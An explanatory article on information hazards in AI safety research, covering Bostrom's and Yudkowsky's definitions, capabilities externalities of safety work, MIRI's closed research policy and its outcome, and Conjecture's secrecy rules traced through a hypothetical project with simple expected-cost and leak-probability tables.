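# Information hazards and restricting AI safety research to trusted people

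## What is an information hazard, and who counts as a trusted researcher?

An information hazard is a risk that arises when the spread, or possible spread, of true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this usual definition in *Information Hazards* (2011). People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have adopted the term, usually shortened to "infohazard", because they worry that what they learn about keeping AI systems from doing serious damage may also help somebody build a more powerful system sooner. Some safety groups and funders have responded by limiting who may join their projects, who may read their results, or what they publish.

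### Bostrom's definition and the narrower use in AI

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is very broad. The information must be true, but the harm can be of any size and fall on anyone. His examples range from the genome of a lethal pathogen to the result of a match that someone had hoped to watch later. Three of his categories are relevant to AI research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared group needs. An attention hazard can arise even from published material, because drawing attention to it shows an adversary with many options which ones are worth pursuing.

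In AI, sharing an idea is often hazardous even without the code, because a competent engineer who reads how a training method works can usually write the code. Drawing attention to an idea can also be hazardous, because most proposed improvements achieve little and knowledge of which ones work is scarce. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), written for the staff of an AI safety company, covers only information that would hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as able as people across most intellectual work). Under this policy, even the news that the company is interested in a known way of training networks faster is hazardous. Debates over who may take part in safety research generally use this narrower sense of "information hazard".

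Many readers take the word differently, to mean information that hurts whoever learns it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* that the word should have only that meaning. His standard example was a spoiler, which someone halfway through a novel would pay not to hear. By contrast, knowing a cheap recipe for nuclear weapons does the average person no harm and might even benefit them, but everyone is worse off once it becomes common knowledge. Yudkowsky settled on "exfohazard" for this kind of information, with a prefix meaning "out" because the danger begins when the information leaves the people who hold it. *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI risk* uses insights into AI capabilities as its main example, and *Can knowledge hurt you?* equates the term with what the researcher Anders Sandberg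 calls external information hazards.

Only some people have adopted the new word. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that people in biodefence already use "infohazard" in Bostrom's sense and should be able to keep it. Conjecture also kept the old word, after noting that it had two meanings.

Bostrom's definition covers harm to anyone, including harm that somebody deserves. He observed that, from a fugitive's point of view, there is an information hazard in the police learning where the fugitive is. Calling a fact an information hazard therefore does not establish that the public gains from concealing it. Bostrom did not try to work out how common or serious harms from information are compared with the benefits of knowledge, and he thought that in many cases the best response is to do nothing. He also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quoted Arthur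 Kantrowitz's essay on secrecy in national security, in which access to deeper secrets brings insiders status and power. Navaie (2026) raised the same concern about AI research in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, which proposed a code that lets researchers withhold hazardous material but added that, without a fixed procedure for deciding what counts as hazardous, the exception could become "a cover for selective opacity".

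### Safety research, capabilities research and the spill between them

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with fewer resources, such as by letting a network reach the same accuracy from less training data. Safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, which includes making them pursue what their developers intend. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into four areas: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (making the systems themselves less hazardous) and systemic safety (reducing risks in the institutions and society around them). The paper's running example is anomaly detection, in which software detects input unlike a model's training data and can warn the operator or trigger a fallback.

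The field has since moved on to more capable systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models that anyone can download.

These definitions sort research by its aim, but a study can have effects beyond its aim. Hendrycks and Mazeika used the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capability, such as accuracy on typical tasks or reasoning on typical problems, that arises as a side effect of safety work. For example, a researcher trying to raise a model's score on some safety measure might produce a model that is safer but otherwise no more capable. She might instead produce one that is safer and also more capable in general, and that general gain would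 be the externality. The effect on overall safety would then be unclear, because a more capable model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage.

This can easily happen in research on truthfulness. A model can become more truthful through improvements in its accuracy, its calibration (how well its confidence matches how often it is right), or its honesty (whether its statements match what it internally represents as true). Any developer would want a more accurate model, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

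*The Expertise Problem* (2022) is an example of researchers pointing out a possible information hazard in their own work. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgements, and developers then train the first model to score well on the predictions. The work was meant to improve safety, because better reward models could help AI systems with tasks whose goals are hard to specify, including alignment research. In the appendix, the researchers concede that better reward models might also make leading systems more capable and so bring forward the danger the work was meant to reduce. They were forecasting this effect, not measuring it, and they also held that the study did not directly advance capabilities on any applied task.

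Researchers can partly measure how much a safety method also advances general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to report two figures for each new method: how much it improves the safety measure, and how much it improves a measure of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Across ordinary image classifiers, accuracy and skill at anomaly detection rise together, so a researcher can improve the safety score just by building a better classifier. Some methods improve the safety score without making the classifier better in general. Because the externality varies between methods within a single topic, it is hard to declare a whole topic safe or unsafe to publish. Benchmarks also measure only gains on the tasks they test, so neither figure will show whether a safety paper contains an insight that helps a developer with a different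 design two years later.

Hendrycks and Mazeika did not regard capabilities as bad in themselves, and they disliked framing safety as opposed to capabilities. Views differ considerably on how worrying it is that safety research can also advance capabilities. The 2026 Singapore document describes much safety research as an area of mutual interest, which rival companies and countries can share with little or no loss of competitive advantage, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists a risk of such cooperation, which is that it could advance the global frontier of potentially harmful capabilities.

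### Acceleration and misuse

People who call a result hazardous may be worried about acceleration, meaning that the finding helps anyone who reads it build stronger AI, even a company with no ill intent. They may instead be worried about misuse, meaning that the finding helps someone attack or deceive. Bostrom had similar categories. A "development hazard" arises from progress in a field regardless of who is competing with whom, while an "enemy hazard" arises when information strengthens an adversary. The match is imperfect because his development hazards also include technologies that a wide range of people could easily abuse.

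The best-known early dispute in AI was about misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that generates text, but held back the weights of its larger versions. Weights are the numbers a network acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. Critics borrowed an argument from computer security, that disclosing a weakness lets defenders fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) found this argument weaker for AI. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically, but there is no comparable fix for readers being fooled by fluent text. The paper covers only deliberate harm, not accidents or wider effects such as military instability.

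Precautions against misuse may do little to prevent research from accelerating AI development. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publication most helps attackers who are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it themselves. The less capable of these attackers need working code or a finished tool, so withholding those slows them down. A well-equipped AI developer, however, may need only the idea in the paper to make faster progress. Similarly, character checks may keep out a fraudster, but a conscientious engineer at an AI company would still use a better training method in their ordinary work.

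Writers seldom say which concern they mean. Navaie uses "information hazard" for material that could make misuse easier, whereas Conjecture's policy is about the speed of progress towards AGI. Some results raise both concerns. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that some research on testing a model for dangerous capabilities is suitable for sharing, but cautions that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive. Such a method might help an attacker, and a developer could plausibly learn from it how to get better performance from a model in general.

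### What a group can restrict

A group that wants to limit a hazard can restrict whom it hires, funds or trains, who sees its unpublished results, and what it publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe note that researchers can decide separately whether to release basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks or easy-to-use tools. For example, a University of Washington team built Grover, a generator of fake news, to study disinformation. The team published the research, code and dataset immediately, but for some months gave the larger model's weights only to researchers who asked by email. A group can also use structured access, which lets people use or study a model under controlled conditions without receiving a copy.

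These choices are independent. Conjecture, for example, was strict about who saw certain results but open about much else. Each of its secret projects had a list of named people, which could exclude Conjecture employees and include people who worked elsewhere, while anyone could discuss the projects it classed as public.

Arguments for closure often shift between restricting who does the research and restricting what gets published. A funder that supports only people it knows, but lets them publish everything, does not stop their findings from spreading. It may still have a reason to be selective, for instance that the people it trains will take their skills to later jobs, possibly at companies that build the most capable systems. That concern is about careers and needs different evidence than a concern about papers. A group that admits strangers freely but publishes nothing for a year limits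 the flow of information while excluding few people from the work. Bostrom also mentions putting less effort into discovering certain things in the first place, which involves no secrecy.

### Grounds for trust

A trusted researcher is someone whom a group, funder or company already vouches for as unlikely to leak or misuse its work. An outsider is a researcher it does not yet vouch for, however skilled. The same person can be trusted by one organisation and an outsider to another, so being an outsider doesn't mean someone is dishonest.

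The usual grounds for vouching for someone test different things. One is personal acquaintance, where a member of the organisation has worked with the candidate and seen how they handle confidential information. This provides good evidence about only a few people, so it favours those who live in the right city or went to the right workshop. A track record can be used to assess more people, but it mostly shows competence, because anyone can read published papers while a history of keeping secrets is hard to show to a stranger. Organisations therefore tend to treat a reputation for research as evidence of discretion. When Conjecture looked for people outside the company to approve the release of its private findings, for example, it suggested prominent alignment researchers.

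A group may treat shared views on AI risk as a test of judgement, because someone who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default will probably notice, unprompted, a hazard that a colleague would take for an ordinary result. But *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI risk* says that alignment researchers' views of the danger differ so much that one person's may look ridiculous to another, and that nobody knows whose is closest to the truth. A group that selects for agreement may therefore pick people who all make the same mistake. It will also turn away people who doubt the danger but would still keep a promise. A security engineer who has done confidential work for twenty years and thinks AGI is far off has a better claim to be trusted with secrets than a new graduate who has read the standard essays on AI risk, but many safety groups would probably be easier for the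 graduate to join.

Signed agreements restrict what people do, whatever they believe, so even a stranger can sign one. Navaie's code would let researchers share sensitive material with vetted third parties, such as teams checking a result, under terms of responsible disclosure. However, agreements deter deliberate leaks more than careless ones, and they can hardly stop people from taking general know-how to their next job. Conjecture asked its staff to sign them but held that trust between organisations rested mostly on the fear of a ruined reputation in a small field. That fear has less effect on newcomers, who have less reputation to lose.

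## Why keep safety research among trusted people?

Research meant to make AI safe can also make it more capable, because people who understand AI better can build it better. Researchers can't easily tell in advance which insights will help with capabilities, far more people work on capabilities than on safety, and nobody can take back a published result. Advocates of restriction conclude that safety researchers should share their results first, or only, with people who will not use them to make AI more capable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI, presented much of this argument in a November 2018 post explaining why MIRI would keep most of its results private by default. Some of the premises are stronger than others, and they apply to some kinds of research better than others.

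### The link between understanding and building

MIRI was then working on "deconfusion", its term for becoming able to think about a topic such as optimisation without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares thought success might leave the available routes to AGI much as they were or open new ones.

Soares compared a harmless success to interval arithmetic. An ordinary computer calculation rounds its numbers and returns a single answer, without recording how far rounding has moved it from the true value. Interval arithmetic represents each quantity as a lower and an upper bound, and each operation returns a new pair of bounds. For example, the square root of a quantity between 1.9 and 2.1 is between about 1.378 and 1.450. This shows the user how large the error can be but doesn't make the calculation faster, so discovering interval arithmetic wouldn't speed up the matrix multiplications that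 neural networks depend on. Soares wrote that if alignment research produces insights like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that capabilities researchers adopt them.

Alternatively, a good theory of alignable AI might become a foundation on which other people build more capable systems. Soares compared this to probability theory, which was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though it cannot recognise a cat in a picture on its own and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. If that happened, he thought it much less clear that wide publication would do good, and he favoured long delays while MIRI worked out what an insight could lead to.

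The analogies show that both outcomes are possible, but not how common each is. Probability theory is also an extreme example, because centuries passed between its beginnings and the first neural networks, and no research group could withhold a result for that long.

Soares conceded that the worry weakens if AGI is near. If deep learning (the training of large neural networks) was about to produce AGI, new foundations would have little time to influence capabilities research, and MIRI's work would matter mainly where it applied directly to deep learning systems. He was unwilling to rely on this because people at MIRI disagreed about how soon AGI would come, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came quickly. The concession also applies only to theory that takes years to have an effect. A technique that makes today's networks easier to train or debug could speed up capabilities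 research within months.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, is closer to that kind of work. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares thought it entirely plausible that a better understanding of modern AI would help capabilities researchers significantly, but guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights. One reader had seen only two papers in which interpretability led to better language models, and thought that most advances came from trying changes to a network's design and keeping whatever worked. But this trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow, so developers might start looking to interpretability for ideas.

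### Effects that are hard to foresee

Soares argued in 2018 that nobody can easily predict which other ideas an insight will lead to five or ten years later. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives this some support. The researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small model and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. After adding other experiments and published estimates, and extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a gain of about 3,360 times.

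Two changes made up 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The larger was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The other was a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. The transformer's advantage also grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. A researcher who tries an idea on a small model may therefore badly underestimate its effect on a large one. The evidence for this is an extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than current models have.

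These findings are also evidence against treating every insight as dangerous. Most of the changes had little effect, and neither of the two that had a large effect came from safety research. A safety researcher with a new result should expect it to have almost no effect on capabilities, but allow for a small chance of a large effect that early tests might not reveal.

If the biggest gains appear only at large scale, it matters a lot who receives a leaked idea. Economists usually model AI capability as the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the computation used in training, so a better algorithm raises everyone's capability by the same proportion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only while a developer has enough computation to exploit them. The closer the world is to that alternative,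 the less it matters if a student or hobbyist learns of a training method, and the more it matters if one of a few very large companies does. Publishing the method still reaches those companies, and a student who later joins one may bring it with them.

### The imbalance in numbers

By one count from 2025, about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research. Many more people work on making AI more capable, and they have much more money and computing power. Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, relied on this imbalance in a May 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong. Leake judged a result by whether it helps alignment more than capabilities, because safety researchers need to finish first. If both groups can read a result, the larger and richer group will probably get more out of it. Leake also suspected that alignment researchers reason more carefully on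 average, and so need other people's ideas less.

One commenter thought that alignment researchers probably need outside ideas more than capabilities researchers do. A capabilities researcher can make a change and see whether the model's score improves, but someone with a theory of how an AI might deceive its developers often has no benchmark to test it on, so they depend on colleagues to notice mistakes.

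Another commenter argued that openness is safer because capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers. Suppose the ratio is more than ten to one and the two groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10%. If they all stopped publishing instead, and this halved their productivity, safety research would slow down by 50%. The 50% figure was an assumption, but the comparison would still favour publishing if the loss were much smaller, because safety researchers advance capabilities far less by staying in safety than they would by switching.

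This calculation's weak point is its assumption that safety researchers contribute to capabilities only in proportion to their numbers. A further reply cited reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers helped develop and which turned text predictors into a widely useful product. The commenter who made the calculation was sceptical of this example. He accepted that people concerned about safety may have sped up AI considerably, but thought they did so by working directly on capabilities.

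### Publication is permanent

A group that keeps a result private can still publish it later, but it can't undo publication. Soares valued this option because MIRI would later know more about where an insight led. It could then decide whether to tell everyone or only other closed safety groups, or groups strongly committed to security and the common good. He also listed drawbacks of waiting, including that other researchers have less time to build on the result and may waste effort rediscovering it in the meantime.

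If safety researchers have to solve their problems before someone builds a dangerous system, they also cannot recover the months they lose when a useful result is kept secret. So even though publication is permanent, a group still has to compare the harm from releasing a result with the harm from delaying it. Waiting is also less valuable when others are close to the same discovery, because secrecy then delays its spread only briefly.

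Soares also favoured privacy for its effect on MIRI's own researchers. They knew that their ideas might help capabilities, and many shied away from thoughts whose implications they had not checked. MIRI's cautious outlook meant treating many insights as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room without a long process, researchers said that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely. This evidence is weak because it consists of impressions from people at the organisation that adopted the policy, with no comparison of what they produced. The benefit also comes from having a private place to think first, so a group could get it and still publish most of its results a few months later.

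### How much to close

Soares's 2023 proposal was narrower than MIRI's policy. He encouraged interpretability researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance the capabilities frontier, meaning the best that any AI system can do. They would share it freely within a network spanning several organisations, whose members had committed not to use their understanding to advance that frontier. He thought stopping the open publication of direct capabilities research was much more important.

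He acknowledged that sharing insights less widely slows research, and that closure would hinder the growth of a field he wanted to see grow, partly because many people can contribute to interpretability a little at a time. He thought public sharing could in principle bring AGI closer and still improve humanity's chances, but suspected that it would not in practice. He also expected that interpretability research successful enough to matter would lead to serious capability gains before it made AI safe, and would have to become private before then. He left researchers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks. His proposal therefore requires them to recognise dangerous insights, which will be difficult if effects are as hard to foresee as he had claimed in 2018.

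Some readers wanted to start preparing. One suggested central lists of trusted people and organisations, confidentiality agreements, and perhaps a forum off the public internet, and was willing to accept slower research. A different reader thought Soares was picturing interpretability as a series of big insights, when much of its value may lie in software tools. These improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. This reader would rather have capabilities six months further ahead in five years, with everyone able to look inside their models easily, than have the delay without the tools.

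Leake's 2024 essay went much further, and urged people to share almost all ideas and research about AI only in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers. Leake argued that research rarely helps only alignment, because a design for an aligned system is just a few changes away from an unaligned one. In answer to likely objections, Leake added that repeating a known idea can do harm by drawing more attention to it, which Bostrom called an attention hazard, and that even a small contribution to capabilities is in the wrong direction. Leake acknowledged that there was no infrastructure for sharing research privately, and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves until there was. Leake thought this would make alignment harder to solve, but would still be better than the existing habit of casual publication.

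In the comments under the essay, Leake softened the claim, saying that it was meant to make people weigh the decision to publish and that some research was generally good to share, such as decision theory and other work on what goals an AI should have. One reader questioned this exemption, asking whether theories of agency wouldn't also help capabilities a little.

In the most detailed replies, commenters questioned whether a stray insight is worth much to a capabilities researcher. Finding out which ideas work usually takes experiments, so a safety researcher with an untested idea will struggle to persuade anyone at an AI company to try it. One commenter said that anyone who does discover a cheap way to improve training, and confirms it in experiments, should think hard before publishing, though he added that such discoveries are seldom accidental. He advised forming high-trust research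 groups, sharing results within them, and considering the side effects before releasing anything more widely.

Other replies were about how secrecy would affect the field. New researchers could not establish themselves if nobody published. A community large enough to compete with AI companies would attract spies and leaks, and one divided into compartments to prevent this might lack the lively discussion needed to solve the problem. One critic asked Leake where "AI research" ends, and whether the rule covered music generation or models of how primates see. Leake's view is that once a result helps capabilities more than alignment, it hardly matters by how much. This rule is simple, but it ignores the size of the benefit to alignment, which a group has to estimate when deciding whether to admit a particular person.

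### A simple admission model

A group could make this decision by comparing the expected benefit and harm of admitting someone. The following model is only illustrative, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. The group admits a person if

b > d × k × h

where b is the person's benefit to safety, d is the chance that they divert the work to capabilities, k is the counterfactual share (the part of the harm that would not have happened anyway), and h is the harm if they do divert it, in the same units as b. Setting b to 1 means that h = 10 describes a harm ten times as large as the person's whole contribution to safety.

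| Chance of diversion (d) | Counterfactual share (k) | Harm (h) | Expected cost | Decision if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 10 | 0.15 | Admit |
| 10% | 0.3 | 10 | 0.30 | Admit |
| 5% | 1 | 20 | 1.00 | Borderline |
| 10% | 1 | 20 | 2.00 | Refuse |

A group that accepts the values of k and h in the top two rows should admit even someone it considers rather risky, because the expected cost reaches 1 only when the chance of diversion is about 33%. With the values in the bottom two rows, it should admit only people whose chance of diversion is below 5%, and few selection processes could establish that about a stranger. Two groups may therefore agree about an applicant's character and still make opposite decisions. Background checks and references help estimate d, but most of the dispute over restriction is about k and h, which depend on the research and the rest of the field.

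In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did early work on RLHF, expected incidental capability gains from safety research to be a small part of total progress, since few people do such research and they are not trying to speed things up. He also thought that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that others would have developed it anyway.

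Staff at Conjecture replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that the field is less efficient than this assumes, because few researchers work at the cutting edge and they can miss things that seem obvious afterwards. Their example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a language model to reason step by step. They said it took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-based game. They also warned that if every alignment researcher reasons that someone else would have made the same advance, the small accelerations add up. This is a problem for estimates of k. If the "someone else" is another safety researcher using the same excuse, the discovery was avoidable, so k should count only discoveries that people outside the safety field would have made.

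They also argued that h is larger than it looks, because a small advance made early can compound into a large one. Rohin Shah, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, answered that compounding adds nothing to the harm if capabilities grow exponentially. The harm is then the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. If capability doubles every year and a leaked insight raises it by 10% overnight, the field reaches every later level about seven weeks sooner, because it would have taken that long to gain the 10% anyway. The same reasoning works for any growth whose pace depends only on the level already reached. But if growth is faster than exponential, a 10% gain saves more time when it comes early, while the field is still slow.

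Shah's rule fails if an advance also changes the pace of research, for instance by attracting investment. One critic of Christiano guessed that OpenAI's ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which had about the same effect as investing an extra $10 billion in capabilities, and credited mostly RLHF. If that is right, h can be very large even for a method that others would soon have found. But the estimate is for a famous public product, and most safety results never become part of one.

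*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives another reason to expect a lower h. It found that developers' private techniques do less to advance the frontier than to make smaller models efficient. A leaked technique may therefore do more to make existing abilities cheaper than to speed up the arrival of the most powerful systems. This is only indirect evidence about safety research, because the finding concerns methods that companies developed for commercial reasons.

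An average value of h can also come mostly from a few very harmful leaks. If 1 leaked result in 100 does harm worth 1,000 units and the rest do none, the average is 10, as in the top row of the table. A group could admit dozens of people under those conditions without seeing a problem, and its clean record would be weak evidence about the danger. Advocates of restriction can always appeal to this possibility, so they need to explain how a particular line of research could produce such a harmful result.

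The model also assumes that admission gives people something they could not get otherwise. If a group will publish its results within weeks, a new member who wants to use them to advance AI capabilities gains only a short head start, along with any training and contacts they pick up. The group then has little reason to turn away someone who could help.

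## How have safety groups kept their research closed?

MIRI and Conjecture have both run closed research programmes and published the rules behind them. MIRI kept most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Conjecture gave each secret project its own list of people who could know about it. MIRI later reported that its main closed project had largely failed, though it did not blame secrecy. Conjecture has published little about how its rules worked in practice.

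### MIRI's policy in practice

MIRI began the research in 2017 and announced the policy in November 2018. Nate Soares described the research only in outline. MIRI wanted a foundation other than gradient descent that would produce systems whose workings people could understand and direct. Gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI's researchers wrote software to test their ideas, but Soares said MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon.

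When MIRI released a result, it usually did so because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Researchers could share an idea internally and consider its dangers only when someone wanted to publish it. MIRI hoped this would preserve the freer thinking that researchers had reported at its closed retreats.

Discussion inside MIRI may have been less free than this suggests. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (CFAR was a training organisation with close ties to MIRI), a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 recalled that it became very secretive as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. It told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, in case someone had to reveal that they had a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. This is one person's recollection of the period before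 the announcement, so it may not describe later practice. But such a rule would undermine the benefit Soares claimed, because researchers can't easily share ideas if they can't ask what their colleagues are doing.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems, get useful criticism from them, and identify potential hires through joint work. Donors would have less evidence that its work deserved support, and keeping secrets would take time and cause social friction. Soares planned to offset some of the harm to recruitment. He still predicted that the policy would considerably speed up MIRI's research.

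MIRI was already recruiting without relying on published results. According to its review of 2018, it ran eight free workshops that year for computer scientists and programmers, which brought in one full-time employee and four interns. It added three research staff in 2018 and expected to have hired six to eight by the end of 2019, short of its original target of ten. Its income does not seem to have suffered much either. MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, although the later figure includes the cost of moving staff during the COVID-19 pandemic. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million in support that MIRI listed for 2020. A closed group may manage with few donors if one of them gives that much.

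### What became of MIRI's closed research

In its first report under the policy, MIRI described its progress on the new research as "steady and significant", but much slower than it wanted, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software.

The same report shows that secrecy made MIRI's progress harder to judge. MIRI still published some research, including work on agent foundations, the theory of how an agent should reason and make decisions. Scott Garrabrant, who led that work, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas during 2018. He judged that the published results fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. MIRI warned against using these scores to measure its overall progress, because more of its research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. It then decided not to register predictions for 2019 because it could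 not tell what it would disclose. Outsiders therefore lost one of the few ways to compare MIRI's results with its expectations. In its 2019 fundraising post, MIRI again described some of its current work without claiming that the selection was representative.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. They had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research or moved to different experiments. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI said it was scaling the work back and looking for approaches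 more likely to succeed.

Secrecy could have contributed to two of the possible causes Soares listed, although he did not list secrecy itself. With more outside criticism, MIRI might have noticed a flaw in the theory sooner or made fewer mistakes in carrying out the work. But outsiders might have had little to offer. Soares had complained in 2018 that people who read MIRI's papers often deeply misunderstood why it was doing the research. His prediction that the policy would speed up research is hard to check. The work was too slow for MIRI, but nobody knows how fast it would have gone in the open.

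If anything, MIRI's other comments in 2020 favoured isolation. During the pandemic many of its researchers lived and worked together in fairly rural places, and MIRI reported that they got feedback sooner and changed direction more readily. The biggest change was to move away from the closed research. However, a group can live in the countryside and still publish everything, so this is evidence for small groups with few distractions more than for secrecy.

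In 2023 MIRI began to give policy work and public communication priority over research, for two reasons unrelated to secrecy. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected.

### Conjecture's rules, followed through one project

Conjecture's policy of July 2022 sorted information into three levels. Only named individuals could know something secret, only certain groups could know something private, and anyone could know something public. A group could be Conjecture itself or another safety organisation. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was the "infohazard coordinator" and had access to every secret and private project. Conjecture designed these rules mainly to prevent accidental leaks, and left protection against spies to other policies.

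To see how the rules work together, suppose that Ana, a researcher at Conjecture, has an idea for a method to find which training examples cause a network to misbehave. The same method might also let a developer discard useless examples and train networks more cheaply.

Ana's project starts as a secret, which is the default for any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. He and Ana discuss what the project covers, where information about it already exists, and who knows or should know about it. They then write an access document that lists Ana, her colleagues Ben and Chloe, and the coordinator. Ana moves her notes to a folder that only these four can open, and the team tries to talk about the project instead of writing about it. The access document may also list some facts that the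 team can share more widely, for instance that Conjecture is studying training data, but these still count as private, so the team can't post them online.

If a colleague asks Chloe what she is doing, she can say only that she has a secret project. At a conference she meets Dev, a statistician from another organisation, who has had a similar idea. She can listen to him but can't discuss her own work, even if she may never get another chance. To add him to the project, she first talks to Ana and then tells the other members, who can object. Ben objects, so the coordinator has to decide, and he lets Dev in. If everyone had agreed, the coordinator could still have refused, but he was supposed to do that only if he knew something about Dev that he could not share. If Dev's organisation also becomes a partner in the project, its own coordinator gets access too.

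Six months later, the team finds that the method is useful for safety and saves developers almost nothing. To make the project private, so that everyone at Conjecture and Dev's organisation can know about it, the four researchers and the coordinator must all agree. To publish it, all the members must agree again, and then a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and two other alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, as these outsiders.

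Suppose instead that Ben tells a friend at an AI company about the method. If he does it deliberately, Conjecture dismisses him, as it would a senior manager. The coordinator judges whether the leak was deliberate, and everyone who knows the secret can see the reasoning. If the coordinator is the suspect, the next person in a fixed line of succession judges instead. If Ben let the information slip, he should report it quickly and will probably keep his job. Conjecture can't dismiss Dev, who works elsewhere, so it relies mostly on his concern for his reputation.

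These rules make it much easier to close a project than to open one, because one request is usually enough to make a new project secret and any member can then prevent its release. A reader of Conjecture's post pointed out that a secret project therefore becomes harder to open as more people learn about it. For example, if each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to the release, five members will all agree 59% of the time, and ten members 35% of the time.

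Another reader thought that outside reviewers could stretch a decision that should take days into months, and wanted one person to be responsible for each decision. This reader also expected a busy coordinator to slow projects down, because teams would put off bringing in people who could help, and suggested deadlines, such as two days to answer a request to add someone to a secret project. The reader also worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, and suggested that two people should know every secret. A second person would also help because staff who know about only a few projects can't easily judge whether the company as a whole is doing more for safety than for capabilities.

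### Conjecture after 2022

One reader asked Conjecture to report after six months on how the policy was working, but acknowledged that such a report might leak information. Conjecture had planned to discuss the policy with all its staff every quarter and, after trying it out for some months, to write better guidelines for deciding which projects should be secret.

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) was still on the company's website in December 2024, nearly unchanged. Conjecture had removed its promise of better guidelines but had not added any new ones. It had also removed the names of the possible outside reviewers, though a later passage still referred to a list of "Trusted Sources" above. One paragraph gave the coordinator's line of succession as job titles, while another used the original first names. Conjecture evidently had not revised the public page with much care, although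 its staff may have been using a newer version internally.

Conjecture has since concentrated on what it calls Cognitive Emulation, an attempt to build AI with human-level abilities that people can understand and control. In 2023 it was still withholding details of this plan under the policy. Rocketlist's *Conjecture*, a job listing from June 2026, lists 18 employees and describes the same project. It doesn't show whether the company still keeps access documents or has ever dismissed anyone for a leak.

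### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture restricted secrets even among its own staff because it believed that "trust does not scale". If each of n people independently keeps all the company's secrets with probability p, the probability that all of them do is pⁿ. Conjecture calculated this for 30 people. The table adds a group of five, and a case in which only one leak in ten reaches someone able and willing to use it.

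| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | No leak among 5 people | No leak among 30 people | No usable leak among 30 people, if 1 leak in 10 is usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 97% |
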